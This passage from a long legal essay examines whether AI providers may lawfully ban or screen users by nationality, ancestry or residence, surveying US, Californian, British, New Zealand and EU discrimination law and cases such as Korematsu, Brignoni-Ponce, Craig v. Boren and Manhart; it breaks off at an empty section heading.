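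One appeals court had already refused to accept group suspicion as grounds for surveillance, a milder measure than a curfew. After the attacks of September 2001, the New York Police Department watched mosques, Muslim student groups and Muslim-owned businesses in New Jersey. Several of the people and organisations affected sued, and a district judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought the police more likely wanted to find terrorists than to discriminate against Muslims. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reinstated it. The judges held that police who deliberately single people out by religion are discriminating intentionally, even if they feel no ill will and want only to protect the public. A good motive may help to justify the policy, but the city would have to prove the justification. The judges compared the programme with the wartime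 treatment of Japanese Americans.

The Third Circuit was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so it assumed the plaintiffs' account was true. The city settled in 2018, and no court ruled on whether the surveillance was lawful. But the judges considered being watched more closely than other people enough of an injury to sue over, even though the police had not detained or excluded the plaintiffs.

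### Ethnicity as one factor among several

In June 2025, armed and masked federal agents began immigration raids at car washes, tow yards, farms and parks across the Los Angeles area. They often seized people before asking any questions. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable seizures, so an agent who stops someone to check immigration status needs reasonable suspicion that this particular person is in the country illegally. Five people whom agents had stopped, together with four associations, sued the government.

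On 11 July 2025 Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong issued a temporary order covering Los Angeles and six other counties. She forbade agents to stop people solely because of these four factors, alone or in any combination:

- their apparent race or ethnicity
- speaking Spanish, or speaking English with an accent
- being in a certain kind of place, such as a bus stop or a car wash
- the type of work they did

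Agents could still consider all four if they also had some further fact about the person. The government asked for the order to be suspended. The Ninth Circuit refused on 1 August in *Vasquez Perdomo v. Noem* (2025), but the U.S. Supreme Court suspended the order on 8 September for the duration of the appeal, in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* (2025). The majority gave no reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained his own vote in an opinion that no other justice joined, so it does not bind lower courts, but it is the only explanation any justice in the majority gave.

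Kavanaugh started from the government's estimate that about 10% of the people in the region, or 2 million out of 20 million, were there illegally. He said many of them looked for day work in certain places, took jobs that need no paperwork, came from Mexico or Central America and spoke little English. He thought such circumstances could together amount to reasonable suspicion, a standard much lower than "more likely than not". He wrote that ethnicity alone could never be enough but could be a "relevant factor" alongside others.

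He took that phrase from *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), a case about the Border Patrol stopping cars near the Mexican border. SCOTUSblog recounts that the justices relied heavily on the government's claim that between 1 million and 12 million unauthorised migrants were in the country and that 85% of them were Mexican. The range was so wide that the government plainly had little idea of the number. The Court still held that a person of Mexican ancestry was likely enough to be a foreigner that officers could consider Mexican appearance when deciding whether to stop a car.

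An AI provider that adds a user's country to a risk score does something similar. Under Kavanaugh's reasoning, each factor raises the score, reasonable suspicion is the threshold, and a low threshold is acceptable because the consequence is supposed to be a short conversation. His one restriction, that ethnicity alone must not meet the threshold, restricts less than it seems to. Two men with strong accents, one from Poland and one from El Salvador, might be waiting for day work outside the same hardware store. If agents question only the Salvadoran, ethnicity has decided who gets stopped, even though it was one of four factors.

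Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected that the four factors describe an enormous number of innocent people. Nearly 47% of the district's population is Latino, and more than 37% of people in Los Angeles County speak Spanish at home. She read *Brignoni-Ponce* as supporting Frimpong. In that case, the Court rejected stops based on the statistics alone and looked for facts about the particular car, such as how the driver behaved, whether it was heavily loaded or whether passengers were trying to hide. None of the four factors is suspicious conduct in that sense, and a person can match all of them by going to work.

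Her percentages and Kavanaugh's together imply that even if every person in the region illegally were Latino, they would make up only about 21% of the Latino population, so an agent who relied on appearance would be wrong about nearly four people in five. The other factors presumably improve the agent's accuracy, but Kavanaugh gave no figure for people who match all four. The factors also overlap, since a Spanish accent adds little new information about someone the agent already believes to be Salvadoran.

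The two justices also disagreed about how much harm a mistaken stop does, which matters because lenient rules about whom to check make sense only if the checks are mild. Kavanaugh wrote that people who are in the country legally "promptly go free" once they explain themselves. Sotomayor pointed to two of the plaintiffs, both US citizens who had tried to explain that they were in the country legally. Agents pushed one against a fence with his arms twisted behind his back and took the other from his job to a warehouse for questioning.

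Kavanaugh also relied on the rules about who may sue. In *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Court had held that a man police put in a chokehold could not get an order against future chokeholds, because he could not show that police were likely to put him in one again. Kavanaugh thought the Los Angeles plaintiffs had the same problem, and that it was worse for them because agents combine many factors. Even if agents had a policy of making forbidden stops, they might have an additional reason the next time they stopped one of these plaintiffs. Stanford Law School's *Whose Common Sense?* answers that the chokehold in *Lyons* was a single breach of policy, whereas the Los Angeles stops were a continuing official practice. If Kavanaugh is right, a government can make its use of group membership hard to challenge by combining it with other factors.

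### The case since September 2025

In December 2025, Kavanaugh wrote in a footnote to his opinion in *Trump v. Illinois* that officers "must not make interior immigration stops or arrests based on race or ethnicity". Epps (2025), in *More thoughts on Justice Kavanaugh's views on race*, considered whether the word "interior" could reconcile this with his September opinion, since *Brignoni-Ponce* was about the border area. It might, but the immigration authorities count everything within 100 air miles of an external boundary as near the border, which includes both Chicago and Los Angeles. The two statements would also be consistent if "based on" meant "based only on", but Kavanaugh did not write that. Epps remained puzzled, and the agents who have to apply the rule may also be unsure what it means.

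Meanwhile the lawsuit in Los Angeles continued, with more evidence. The court found that agents regularly arrested people without a warrant and without assessing whether they were likely to escape. In September 2026 it ordered agents to make that assessment for each person before any warrantless arrest, according to ACLU SoCal's *Federal Court Blocks Unlawful Warrantless Immigration Arrests in Southern California* (2026).

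On 23 October Frimpong ruled on the stops again, finding that the plaintiffs would probably be able to prove a policy of stopping people just because they looked Latino, or Latino and working class (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). She stressed that this was not a final decision. *Calif. judge cites 'mountain of evidence' ICE racially profiled Latinos* (Pinder, 2026) reports that she relied partly on body-camera footage and cited dozens of cases in which officers explicitly used a person's apparent Latino race. The government argued that it trains agents to follow the law, but according to *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California* (Matthews, 2026), she thought this could not outweigh the evidence of what they did in practice.

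Frimpong's new order is closer to Kavanaugh's view than the outcome suggests. *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026) quotes its main term, which requires an agent to consider all the circumstances and says the agent "may not rely solely on" a person's appearing to be low-income or working-class and Latino. Ports of entry and checkpoints are exempt. Both judges therefore accept that ethnicity alone is not enough, and neither rules it out as one factor among others. They differ on what else is needed. For Frimpong, looking poor as well as Latino does not amount to individualized suspicion, while Kavanaugh accepted a type of job, a place and a language as sufficient additions.

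She relied on both the Fourth Amendment and the Fifth, which requires the federal government to give people equal protection of the law. Kavanaugh's September opinion had discussed only the Fourth, so it does not address her Fifth Amendment reasoning. The government has appealed, and her order may not last. Bennett and Barajas (2026) reported in September, in *For Central Valley farmworkers, a court order brought calm*, that an order restricting warrantless immigration arrests elsewhere in California was already on hold.

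### Race, ancestry and citizenship in constitutional law today

When a government classifies people by race or ancestry, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the government usually loses. The test applies even when race is one factor among many. In 2023 the Court applied it to universities that had considered race alongside grades, essays and much else, and the universities lost. This is hard to reconcile with *Brignoni-Ponce*, which lets a Border Patrol agent count Mexican appearance against a driver. Formally, the two lines of cases interpret different parts of the Constitution, and the justices have not yet had to choose between them.

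For citizenship, the standard of review depends on whether a state or the federal government draws the line. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the Court applied strict scrutiny to states that denied welfare benefits to foreign residents. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), it let Congress withhold a form of Medicare from foreigners who had not lived in the country for five years as permanent residents, and required little more than a reasonable explanation. The Court gave Congress more leeway because the federal government is responsible for immigration and foreign affairs, which was also Roberts's reason for reviewing the entry ban leniently.

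That leniency has some limits. On the same day as *Mathews*, in *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, the Court struck down a federal agency's rule that barred nearly all foreigners from the civil service. The agency had defended the rule partly on foreign-policy grounds, which were outside its responsibilities. The justices suggested that the same rule might survive if Congress or the President adopted it openly, and President Gerald Ford adopted it within months.

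A federal rule against Chinese nationals would therefore have a good chance of surviving in court, especially if the President imposed it and gave a security reason. The same rule extended to Americans with Chinese parents would almost certainly be struck down. Neither outcome would determine what an AI company may do on its own initiative, because the Constitution restrains governments, while private firms are bound mainly by discrimination statutes.

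## The discrimination law that binds private companies

Fred Korematsu could argue that his exclusion violated the Constitution, because the army had ordered it. Users banned by OpenAI or Anthropic can rarely make that argument, because the companies are private. This is a large difference between *Korematsu* and misuse screening, but it doesn't always favour the companies, since some discrimination statutes forbid distinctions that the Constitution lets the federal government draw. For example, a San Francisco business that turns away every Russian citizen may well be breaking California law, even though the President could probably keep the same people out of the country.

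### When the government is behind the ban

Under the state action doctrine, courts apply the Constitution to a private body only if the government is responsible for what that body did. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a non-profit that ran public access television channels in Manhattan had suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. The city had chosen the non-profit, and the state regulated the channels closely. The U.S. Supreme Court still held that the producers had no free speech claim, because a private body's work makes it a state actor only if that work is "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State", as running elections is. A licence, a government contract or heavy regulation is not enough. Selling access to a language model is clearly not work reserved exclusively to the state, even if the seller also works for the Pentagon.

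The answer can change when the government makes the decision itself. In 1960 the manager of a Kress store in Greenville, South Carolina, closed his lunch counter and told ten Black students to leave, and the police arrested them for trespass. A city ordinance required restaurants to separate customers by race. In *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963), the Supreme Court threw out the convictions. The Court thought it didn't matter whether the manager would have done the same without the ordinance, because the city had taken the choice away from him.

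Courts are more reluctant to hold a company liable for obeying the government. In *Sutton v. Providence St. Joseph Medical Center* (1999), a hospital refused to hire a man who, for religious reasons, would not give his Social Security number. The hospital said federal law required it to collect the number. The Ninth Circuit held that complying with a law that applies to everyone does not by itself turn a private employer into a state actor. An order addressed to one named company would make a stronger case for treating that company as a state actor, but the obvious defendant is still the government. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny two models to foreign nationals, the customer that sued named the government as a defendant but not Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

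Officials can also pressure a company without issuing an order. The National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court held that officials can violate the First Amendment by coercing third parties not to deal with a disfavoured group. By the same logic, if an official privately told an AI company that its next contract depended on closing the accounts of Americans with Iranian surnames, those users should have an equal protection claim against the official. But they would have to find out about the conversation and show that it was a threat, because officials are free to persuade.

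### An equal right to make contracts

The oldest federal statute that a banned user could invoke is 42 U.S.C. § 1981, which grew out of the Civil Rights Act of 1866. It gives everyone "within the jurisdiction of the United States" the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". A ChatGPT subscription is a contract, and the statute protects would-be customers as well as existing ones. The 1866 Act protected only citizens, but Congress extended the protection to "all persons" in 1870, partly to help Chinese immigrants targeted by California laws. That history would be relevant to a challenge under the statute if an American company barred Chinese nationals.

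Ancestry is the clearest ground for a discrimination claim. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), a US citizen born in Iraq said that a private college had denied him tenure because he was an Arab. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the college's argument that the decision could not have been racial because Arabs are Caucasian. Nineteenth-century reference books and members of Congress had used the word "race" for Germans, Jews and many other groups, so the Court concluded that the statute forbids discrimination based on "ancestry or ethnic characteristics". The professor would still have to prove that the college acted because he was born an Arab, and not solely because of the country he came from. An AI provider that refused everyone of Chinese descent would therefore be breaking the law, but one that refused everyone born in China, whatever their descent, could argue that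 it was not.

The plaintiff also has to prove intent. In *Comcast Corp. v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court held that she must also show that the company would have agreed to the contract if not for her race. This is very hard for someone who suspects that ancestry was one input to a risk score, because she must show that her account would have stayed open without that input, and only the provider knows how much it counted. A court can order the provider to disclose this, but usually only after she has alleged enough facts to make her claim plausible.

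The law is less settled on whether private companies may discriminate by nationality. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce*, a bank had refused a credit card to an Indian citizen living legally in the United States. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in the late 1980s that § 1981 does not stop private companies from discriminating against foreigners. Congress amended the statute in 1991 to specify that it covers "nongovernmental discrimination". In *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998), the Second Circuit, in New York, concluded that foreigners could now sue private parties. It is unclear how much of the Fifth Circuit's ruling survives the amendment.

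In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, considered the reverse situation. Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalised US citizen, said Meta had refused to hire him because it preferred foreigners on temporary visas, whom it could pay less. Two of the three judges held that he could sue. Meta had argued that the law only guaranteed everyone at least the rights of white citizens, so a citizen could never have less than it guaranteed. The majority answered that "the same" right does not mean "at least as great as". The dissenting judge preferred Meta's reading, which the Fifth Circuit had adopted in 1986. In February 2025, Meta again failed to have the case dismissed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Platforms Loses Bid to Dismiss Citizenship Bias Case* (2025).

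In *Rajaram*, Meta accepted the point that helps a foreigner, which is that § 1981 protects noncitizens. Even the dissent described the 1870 change as a ban on discriminating against them. But the court did not rule on this point, because nobody disputed it, and the case concerned jobs rather than access to an AI service.

A ban on only Russian citizens would also raise a question that *Rajaram* does not settle. Canadians and Kenyans could still subscribe, so the provider could argue that it is not discriminating against foreigners in general, only distinguishing between countries of origin, which § 1981 does not forbid. A Russian could reply that the statute requires a comparison with American citizens, who can buy a subscription when he cannot. The Ninth Circuit's literal reading of "the same" seems to favour him.

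However, he would have to be in the United States. Most of the people an American provider might exclude by nationality live elsewhere, and § 1981 probably doesn't protect them.

### Public accommodations, online and off

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in places open to the public. Congress had segregated hotels, restaurants and theatres in mind, and the statute lists establishments of that kind. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber complained that AOL tolerated abuse of Muslims in its chat rooms, and a federal court in Virginia held that a chat room is not a "place" the statute covers. Other courts might disagree, but a chatbot does not closely resemble the establishments on the list. A successful plaintiff under Title II can win an injunction but not damages.

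Its protection for "national origin" probably doesn't extend to nationality either. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the same words in employment law don't cover citizenship. A Texas clothing company had refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza because she was still a Mexican citizen. It evidently didn't object to Mexican ancestry, since more than 96% of the workers at its San Antonio division had it. A citizenship rule can still be illegal if an employer uses it to keep out people of a particular national origin.

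California law is much broader. The Unruh Civil Rights Act, section 51 of California's Civil Code, entitles everyone in the state to full and equal services "in all business establishments of every kind whatsoever". Protected characteristics include ancestry and national origin, and in 2015 the legislature added citizenship, primary language and immigration status through *SB 600*. The Act also applies when a business is mistaken about a person's characteristics, so a provider that turned away a Ukrainian because it took her for a Russian could not use the mistake as a defense.

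Primary language could matter a good deal for classifiers. A user in California who writes her prompts in Mandarin would have a claim if a provider deliberately treated Mandarin as a warning sign. But California courts generally require intentional discrimination, and a rule that merely affects one group more than others does not qualify. Her claim would be harder to win if the classifier had accidentally learned to treat Mandarin as a warning sign from records of past bans. It is an open question whether the discrimination becomes intentional if the provider notices the pattern and keeps using the classifier.

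The Act applies to online businesses. Robert White, a bankruptcy lawyer, visited the website of the payments company Square, read terms that barred bankruptcy lawyers from the service, and left without signing up. In *White v. Square, Inc.* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that someone in his position can sue without first accepting the terms if he intended to use the service. The Ninth Circuit then revived his lawsuit in *Robert White v. Square, Inc.* (2019). Neither court decided whether Square had broken the law, and the Act does not list occupation as a protected characteristic.

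The Act does not list residence or corporate ownership, so it gives little protection to users a provider blocks for connecting from an unsupported country, or to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. But a plaintiff who wins a claim based on a listed characteristic can collect at least $4,000 for each violation without proving any loss, so a provider that unlawfully turned away 10,000 Californians could owe $40 million.

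### What a provider could say in its defence

One possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of someone else's content. Around 1 May 2015, Facebook blocked users in India from seeing the page of Sikhs for Justice, a non-profit based in New York. The group sued under Title II and the Unruh Act, alleging that Facebook had discriminated either on its own or at the Indian government's request. According to Midpage's *Sikhs for Justice* (2015), the district court held that Section 230 barred the Title II claim because deciding whether to remove a page is a publisher's function. It dismissed the Unruh claim without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit agreed about Title II, saying it had found no authority that exempted Title II discrimination claims from Section 230.

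An AI provider probably couldn't use the same argument to defend a ban. Sikhs for Justice wrote its own page, but Claude's answers are written by Claude, not by the user. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect content an AI system generates. A user's prompts are the user's own content, but the provider doesn't normally publish them. Refusing customers because of their nationality looks more like a bank refusing to open an account than an editor deciding what to publish.

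Another part of Section 230 protects services that block "objectionable" material in good faith. The Volokh Conspiracy, in *No U.S. discrimination claims against Facebook for blocking 'Sikhs For Justice' page*, noted that the Ninth Circuit had not discussed it. A provider might invoke it after blocking requests for malware, but a person's nationality is not "material". The Ninth Circuit still reads Section 230 broadly. In April it relied on the law to dismiss a case about Facebook's algorithms, as Curley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Finds Section 230 Blocks Meta Genocide Claims*.

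Arbitration clauses could keep many claims out of court. Customers who accept one must take disputes to a private arbitrator, usually alone. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that companies can use these clauses to prevent class actions even where state law would allow them. Pursuing a claim alone is rarely worth the trouble for someone who has lost a $20 subscription. The *Square* ruling offers a partial way around this, because someone who reads discriminatory terms and leaves has not agreed to arbitrate.

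A provider's best defence would usually be a neutral reason for the ban. When a plaintiff has no direct evidence of discrimination, US courts usually ask her first to show facts that suggest it. The company then gives a legitimate reason, and she has to prove that the reason is a pretext. A provider might say that it closed an account because of forty requests for code to steal passwords. The user would then want evidence that other people made similar requests and kept their accounts. Screening by conduct is fairer to users, and it is also easier to defend legally, but only if the provider keeps records of what it relied on.

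A provider that bans a user under an explicit group rule cannot give a neutral reason for the ban, because it banned the user for belonging to the group. The provider may want to stop cyberattacks, but the Third Circuit held in the case about the New York police that a good motive does not make discrimination unintentional.

The remaining defence is compliance with federal law. The Unruh Act confers no right that is "conditioned or limited by law", and it permits discrimination based on verified immigration status where federal law requires it. A valid federal order would also override a conflicting state statute. Cases are harder when federal law makes it convenient to exclude foreigners but does not require it, and American employers have already tested that defence.

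### General Motors and the foreign passports

US export law restricts who may receive certain technology. Giving it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, which is known as a deemed export. Showing some designs to an engineer from India on a temporary visa may therefore require a licence, while showing them to her American colleague does not. Noncitizens who are permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum are also exempt, because the rules treat them as "U.S. persons".

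General Motors had to find out which of its workers were U.S. persons. According to the Justice Department, until at least September 2021 the company did this partly by requiring permanent residents to produce an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. The passport was useless for this purpose because it shows nationality, which is irrelevant under export law for a permanent resident. A green card would have proved the worker's status. The requirement could also be impossible to meet for someone whose home government refused to renew her passport.

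US employers must check that every new worker has permission to work, and the worker may choose which of the accepted documents to show. GM also combined this check with its export check from at least July 2019 until May 2021, and so asked newly hired foreigners for particular documents that they did not have to show.

The department concluded that both practices broke the Immigration and Nationality Act, which restricts discrimination by citizenship and national origin in hiring. In April 2023 GM agreed to pay $365,000, separate the two checks, stop demanding the passports, train its staff and accept monitoring. It admitted no wrongdoing (van der Luit-Drummond, 2023, *General Motors settles DoJ claims of immigration-related bias*). Because GM settled, no court ruled on the department's view of the law.

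The department stated that view more generally in its fact sheet *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). Export rules contain no hiring requirements, so an employer cannot use them to justify reserving a job for US citizens. The employer may need to apply for a licence for some workers, and it may ask about their status for that purpose. It can hire by citizenship only if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it to. Employment law has other exceptions. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) mentions one for national security in Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

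Enforcement has since changed direction. The department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that the company discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and cited export law as the reason, but it moved to drop the case in February 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a new federal emphasis on employers biased against Americans. The statute has not changed, and a later administration could return to the earlier priorities.

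All of this is employment law, and the Immigration and Nationality Act's rules on hiring do not cover customers. GM could also ask each new employee a few questions and apply for licences where it needed them, whereas an AI provider with hundreds of millions of users could hardly seek a licence for each foreigner. Still, the GM settlement suggests two questions for any provider that cites export law when it excludes people: whether a rule or order requires the exclusion, and whether the provider checks the fact on which that rule depends. If the rule exempts permanent residents, for example, a passport check will exclude many people whom the government never asked the provider to exclude.

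### Britain, New Zealand and the European Union

Outside the United States, a user's protection against a nationality ban depends heavily on where they live. Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies to anyone who provides a service to the public, and it defines race to include colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. A company that openly refuses Russian citizens discriminates directly. The Act has no general defence for direct race discrimination, though it allows proportionate measures to safeguard national security. A rule based on something else, such as residence, can be indirect discrimination if it puts one nationality at a particular disadvantage, unless the company can show that the rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

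British law may also forbid extra checks. In 2001 the government posted immigration officers at Prague airport to stop people from flying to London to claim asylum. Most people who planned to claim asylum were Roma, and the officers questioned Roma travellers for longer and believed them less. According to figures from campaigners who watched the checks, the officers refused almost nine in ten Roma and about two in a thousand other passengers. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held in 2004 that this was direct discrimination under an earlier statute. Lady Hale accepted that the officers' suspicion had some basis, but she thought the law was meant to ensure that each person is treated as an individual, even when generalisations about the group are true. An AI provider that asked only Russians for extra documents would find it hard to show how its practice differed from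 the one in Prague.

New Zealand's Human Rights Act 1993 also states that "national origins" includes nationality and citizenship, and it forbids refusing services to the public on that ground. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that a Russian citizen living there told Reddit users that Anthropic had blocked him after he uploaded his passport. The Act could help him, but he would have to show that his nationality was the reason, and he might face an argument about whether the Act applies to a decision the company made in California.

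The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers goods and services, but it protects only racial and ethnic origin and excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. It can be strict within that limit, as a case involving CHEZ, an electricity company in Bulgaria, shows. CHEZ normally put its meters no more than 1.7 metres above the ground, but in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa it put them six or seven metres up because, it said, people there often tampered with them. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper there who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

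In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that she could rely on the directive. The practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had adopted it because of the residents' ethnicity, and otherwise could still be indirect discrimination unless CHEZ had no less harmful way to prevent the tampering. The judges noted that the company had treated everyone in the district as a suspect for many years, including people who had never tampered with a meter. They left the final decision to the Bulgarian courts. The case resembles group-based misuse screening more closely than *Korematsu* does, because it involved a private company, a real misuse problem and a location that stood in for ethnicity.

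Two years later, the same court read the directive more narrowly in a case about identity checks. A Danish lender, Jyske Finans, asked a customer for a passport or residence permit because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia. He was a Danish citizen, and the lender did not ask the same of his Danish-born partner. The lender said it was guarding against money laundering. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, and it found no direct or indirect discrimination. If an AI provider asked an EU resident for extra identity documents because of his birthplace, he would therefore have a weak claim under the directive, though some member states have broader laws.

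The EU's Geo-blocking Regulation of 2018 may also fill part of the gap. It bars companies from refusing many online services for reasons related to a customer's nationality or place of residence. It protects only consumers who live in the EU or have EU citizenship, so its wording would cover a Russian living in Berlin. But its purpose was to stop sellers from dividing up the EU's internal market, and using it against a ban on Russian passport holders would be new.

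Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the company must let the person obtain human review and contest the result. Automated decisions that use data on ethnic origin face tighter limits, but nationality is not on the list of specially protected data.

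Having a staff member approve every automated recommendation may not be enough to escape the rule. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in several of Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Those drivers, however, had lost their source of income. Losing a coding tool that a freelancer depends on for work might also be significant enough for the rule to apply, but losing a chatbot used to plan holidays probably is not.

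The table covers cases in which a provider deliberately refuses a customer on one of four grounds and no government has ordered it to. Residence means the country where the customer lives, and corporate control means foreign ownership of the customer's firm. The table omits the GDPR because that law limits how a company makes decisions, regardless of the ground.

| Law | Ancestry | Nationality | Residence | Corporate control |
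|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: § 1981 | Forbidden | Unsettled, especially for a ban on one nationality | Allowed | Allowed |
| US: Title II | Unsettled online | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| California: Unruh Act | Forbidden | Forbidden; unsettled how far federal law excuses it | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Britain: Equality Act | Forbidden | Forbidden, with a national security exception | Allowed if proportionate | Probably allowed if proportionate |
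| New Zealand: Human Rights Act | Forbidden | Forbidden; reach over foreign providers unsettled | Allowed with good reason | Probably allowed with good reason |
| EU: Race Equality Directive | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed unless it stands in for ethnic origin | Probably allowed |
| EU: Geo-blocking Regulation | Not addressed | Unsettled for non-EU citizens | Forbidden between EU countries | Not addressed |

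## Craig v. Boren and the arithmetic of group statistics

Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer (3.2% alcohol) at 18 but made men wait until 21. State law classed the beer as "nonintoxicating". Curtis Craig, who was too young to buy it, and Carolyn Whitener, who had a licence to sell it, challenged the law. The state defended it with a statistical comparison between the restricted group and everyone else, which the Court never had in *Korematsu*. By the state's figures, police had arrested about 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, but only 0.18% of women that age. The U.S. Supreme Court still struck the law down, seven to two, in *Craig v. Boren* (1976).

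### Why an elevenfold difference was not enough

Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that a law that distinguishes between men and women must serve an important aim and be "substantially related" to it. Lawyers now call this test intermediate scrutiny, because it falls between rational basis review and strict scrutiny. Brennan assumed for the sake of argument that Oklahoma's aim was road safety, although the state's lawyer could not say whether it was.

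Brennan's main objection was that 2% is a small number. A shopkeeper who treats every young man as a drunk driver will, on these figures, be wrong about 98% of them. The elevenfold ratio doesn't lower that error rate, because it compares men with women, while she is judging the man at the counter. Brennan called the fit between being male and driving drunk "unduly tenuous". Justice John Paul Stevens, concurring, objected to "visiting the sins of the 2% on the 98%".

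Justice William Rehnquist had a good answer in his dissent. Police had arrested only about 1% of the whole age group, so a ban on selling beer to anyone under 21 would fit the statistics even worse, yet he trusted that it would be constitutional. He thought a court reviewing unequal treatment should ask whether the problem is common enough in the restricted group, compared with the other group, to justify treating them differently, and here it plainly was. He also considered the right to buy weak beer a very minor interest.

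Rehnquist is right that low precision doesn't make a rule discriminatory, since most preventive rules restrict many harmless people. But a high ratio isn't enough to justify a rule either. If eleven men in a million and one woman in a million drove drunk, the ratio would be the same, but restricting all men would be absurd. A state can use the ratio to decide which group to restrict if it must restrict one, but it needs the precision to know how many of the people it restricts are harmless. When a rule covers everyone, the voters it restricts can get rid of it, which is much harder for a minority to do.

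The figures were less reliable than either side's argument suggested. Police had arrested 427 young men and 24 young women for drunk driving, a ratio of almost eighteen. The ratio falls to eleven only when arrests for drunkenness, 966 and 102, are added, so the 2% probably covers both offences. If so, closer to 0.6% of young men were arrested for drunk driving.

A roadside survey in Oklahoma City found a smaller difference. Among drivers under 20, 14.6% of the men and 11.5% of the women had more than 0.01% alcohol in their blood. Men made up 78% of those drivers, which implies about four and a half times as many young men as young women on the road with alcohol in their blood. That is still a large gap, but much smaller than the eighteenfold gap in arrests. The survey's 0.01% threshold is very low, so the men above it may have been drunker than the women, or the police may have been readier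 to arrest them. Brennan suspected the police, and suggested in a footnote that "reckless" young men end up in the arrest statistics while young women are "chivalrously escorted home".

Another footnote discusses ethnic and religious groups, which makes the case more relevant to *Korematsu*. Brennan wrote that if statistics were enough, states could favour Jews and Italian Catholics over all other Americans in their alcohol laws, because studies regularly found the least problem drinking in those two groups. Several states had made it a crime to sell alcohol to Native Americans, and Florida repealed its law only in 1972.

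The Court still accepts some laws that classify people by group under this test. In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), it upheld state laws that keep transgender girls and women off female sports teams. Napa Legal Institute's *Supreme Court Holds States May Exclude Men from Women's Sports Programs* explains that the Court judged the laws by how well they addressed safety and fairness in general, so the states did not have to consider individual cases. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds West Virginia, Idaho bans on transgender athletes* (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that fairly assessing each athlete's physical capabilities would be "an almost impossible task" for a judge.

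That argument fails where someone is already assessing individuals. Alabama used to make only husbands liable for alimony, even though its judges already reviewed each couple's finances at a hearing. In *Orr v. Orr* (1979), which Oregon State University's *Equal Protection* reprints in part, the Court saw no reason to use sex as a proxy for need when the judge could look at the need itself. AI providers are in a similar position to Alabama's judges because their classifiers already examine what each user asks for.

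### A true generalisation about women

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than its male employees, because the women would live a few years longer on average and so collect more payments. Unlike Oklahoma's statistics, which were open to dispute, this difference in lifespan was undisputed. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court still held that the higher contributions were illegal job discrimination under Title VII.

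Stevens, this time writing for the majority, pointed out that many women die sooner than the average man. Such a woman would have taken home less pay throughout her career and received nothing in return. Even a "true generalization about the class" was not a good enough reason to disadvantage someone it didn't fit.

The department had a better excuse than Oklahoma, because it could not have learned, even by holding hearings, which of its employees would die young. Stevens accepted this but still ruled against the department, because the statute protects each "individual" and has no exception for employers who can show that a group costs more. He noted that actuaries could surely find differences in life expectancy by race or national origin too, and that Congress could not have meant employers to set pay by them. In all group insurance some people subsidise others, as fit people subsidise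 unfit people, and he thought only habit made one such subsidy seem less fair than another. In *Arizona v. Norris*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) applied the same rule to plans that took equal contributions but paid women less each month.

*Manhart* is about employers, so it doesn't bind a company selling access to a chatbot. Its reasoning is also easier to accept for pensions than for security. The department could spread the extra cost over 12,000 employees at a modest charge to each, but a provider that ignores a real difference in misuse rates may leave all the resulting harm to a few victims who never agreed to share the risk.

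### A hypothetical provider with a hundred misusers

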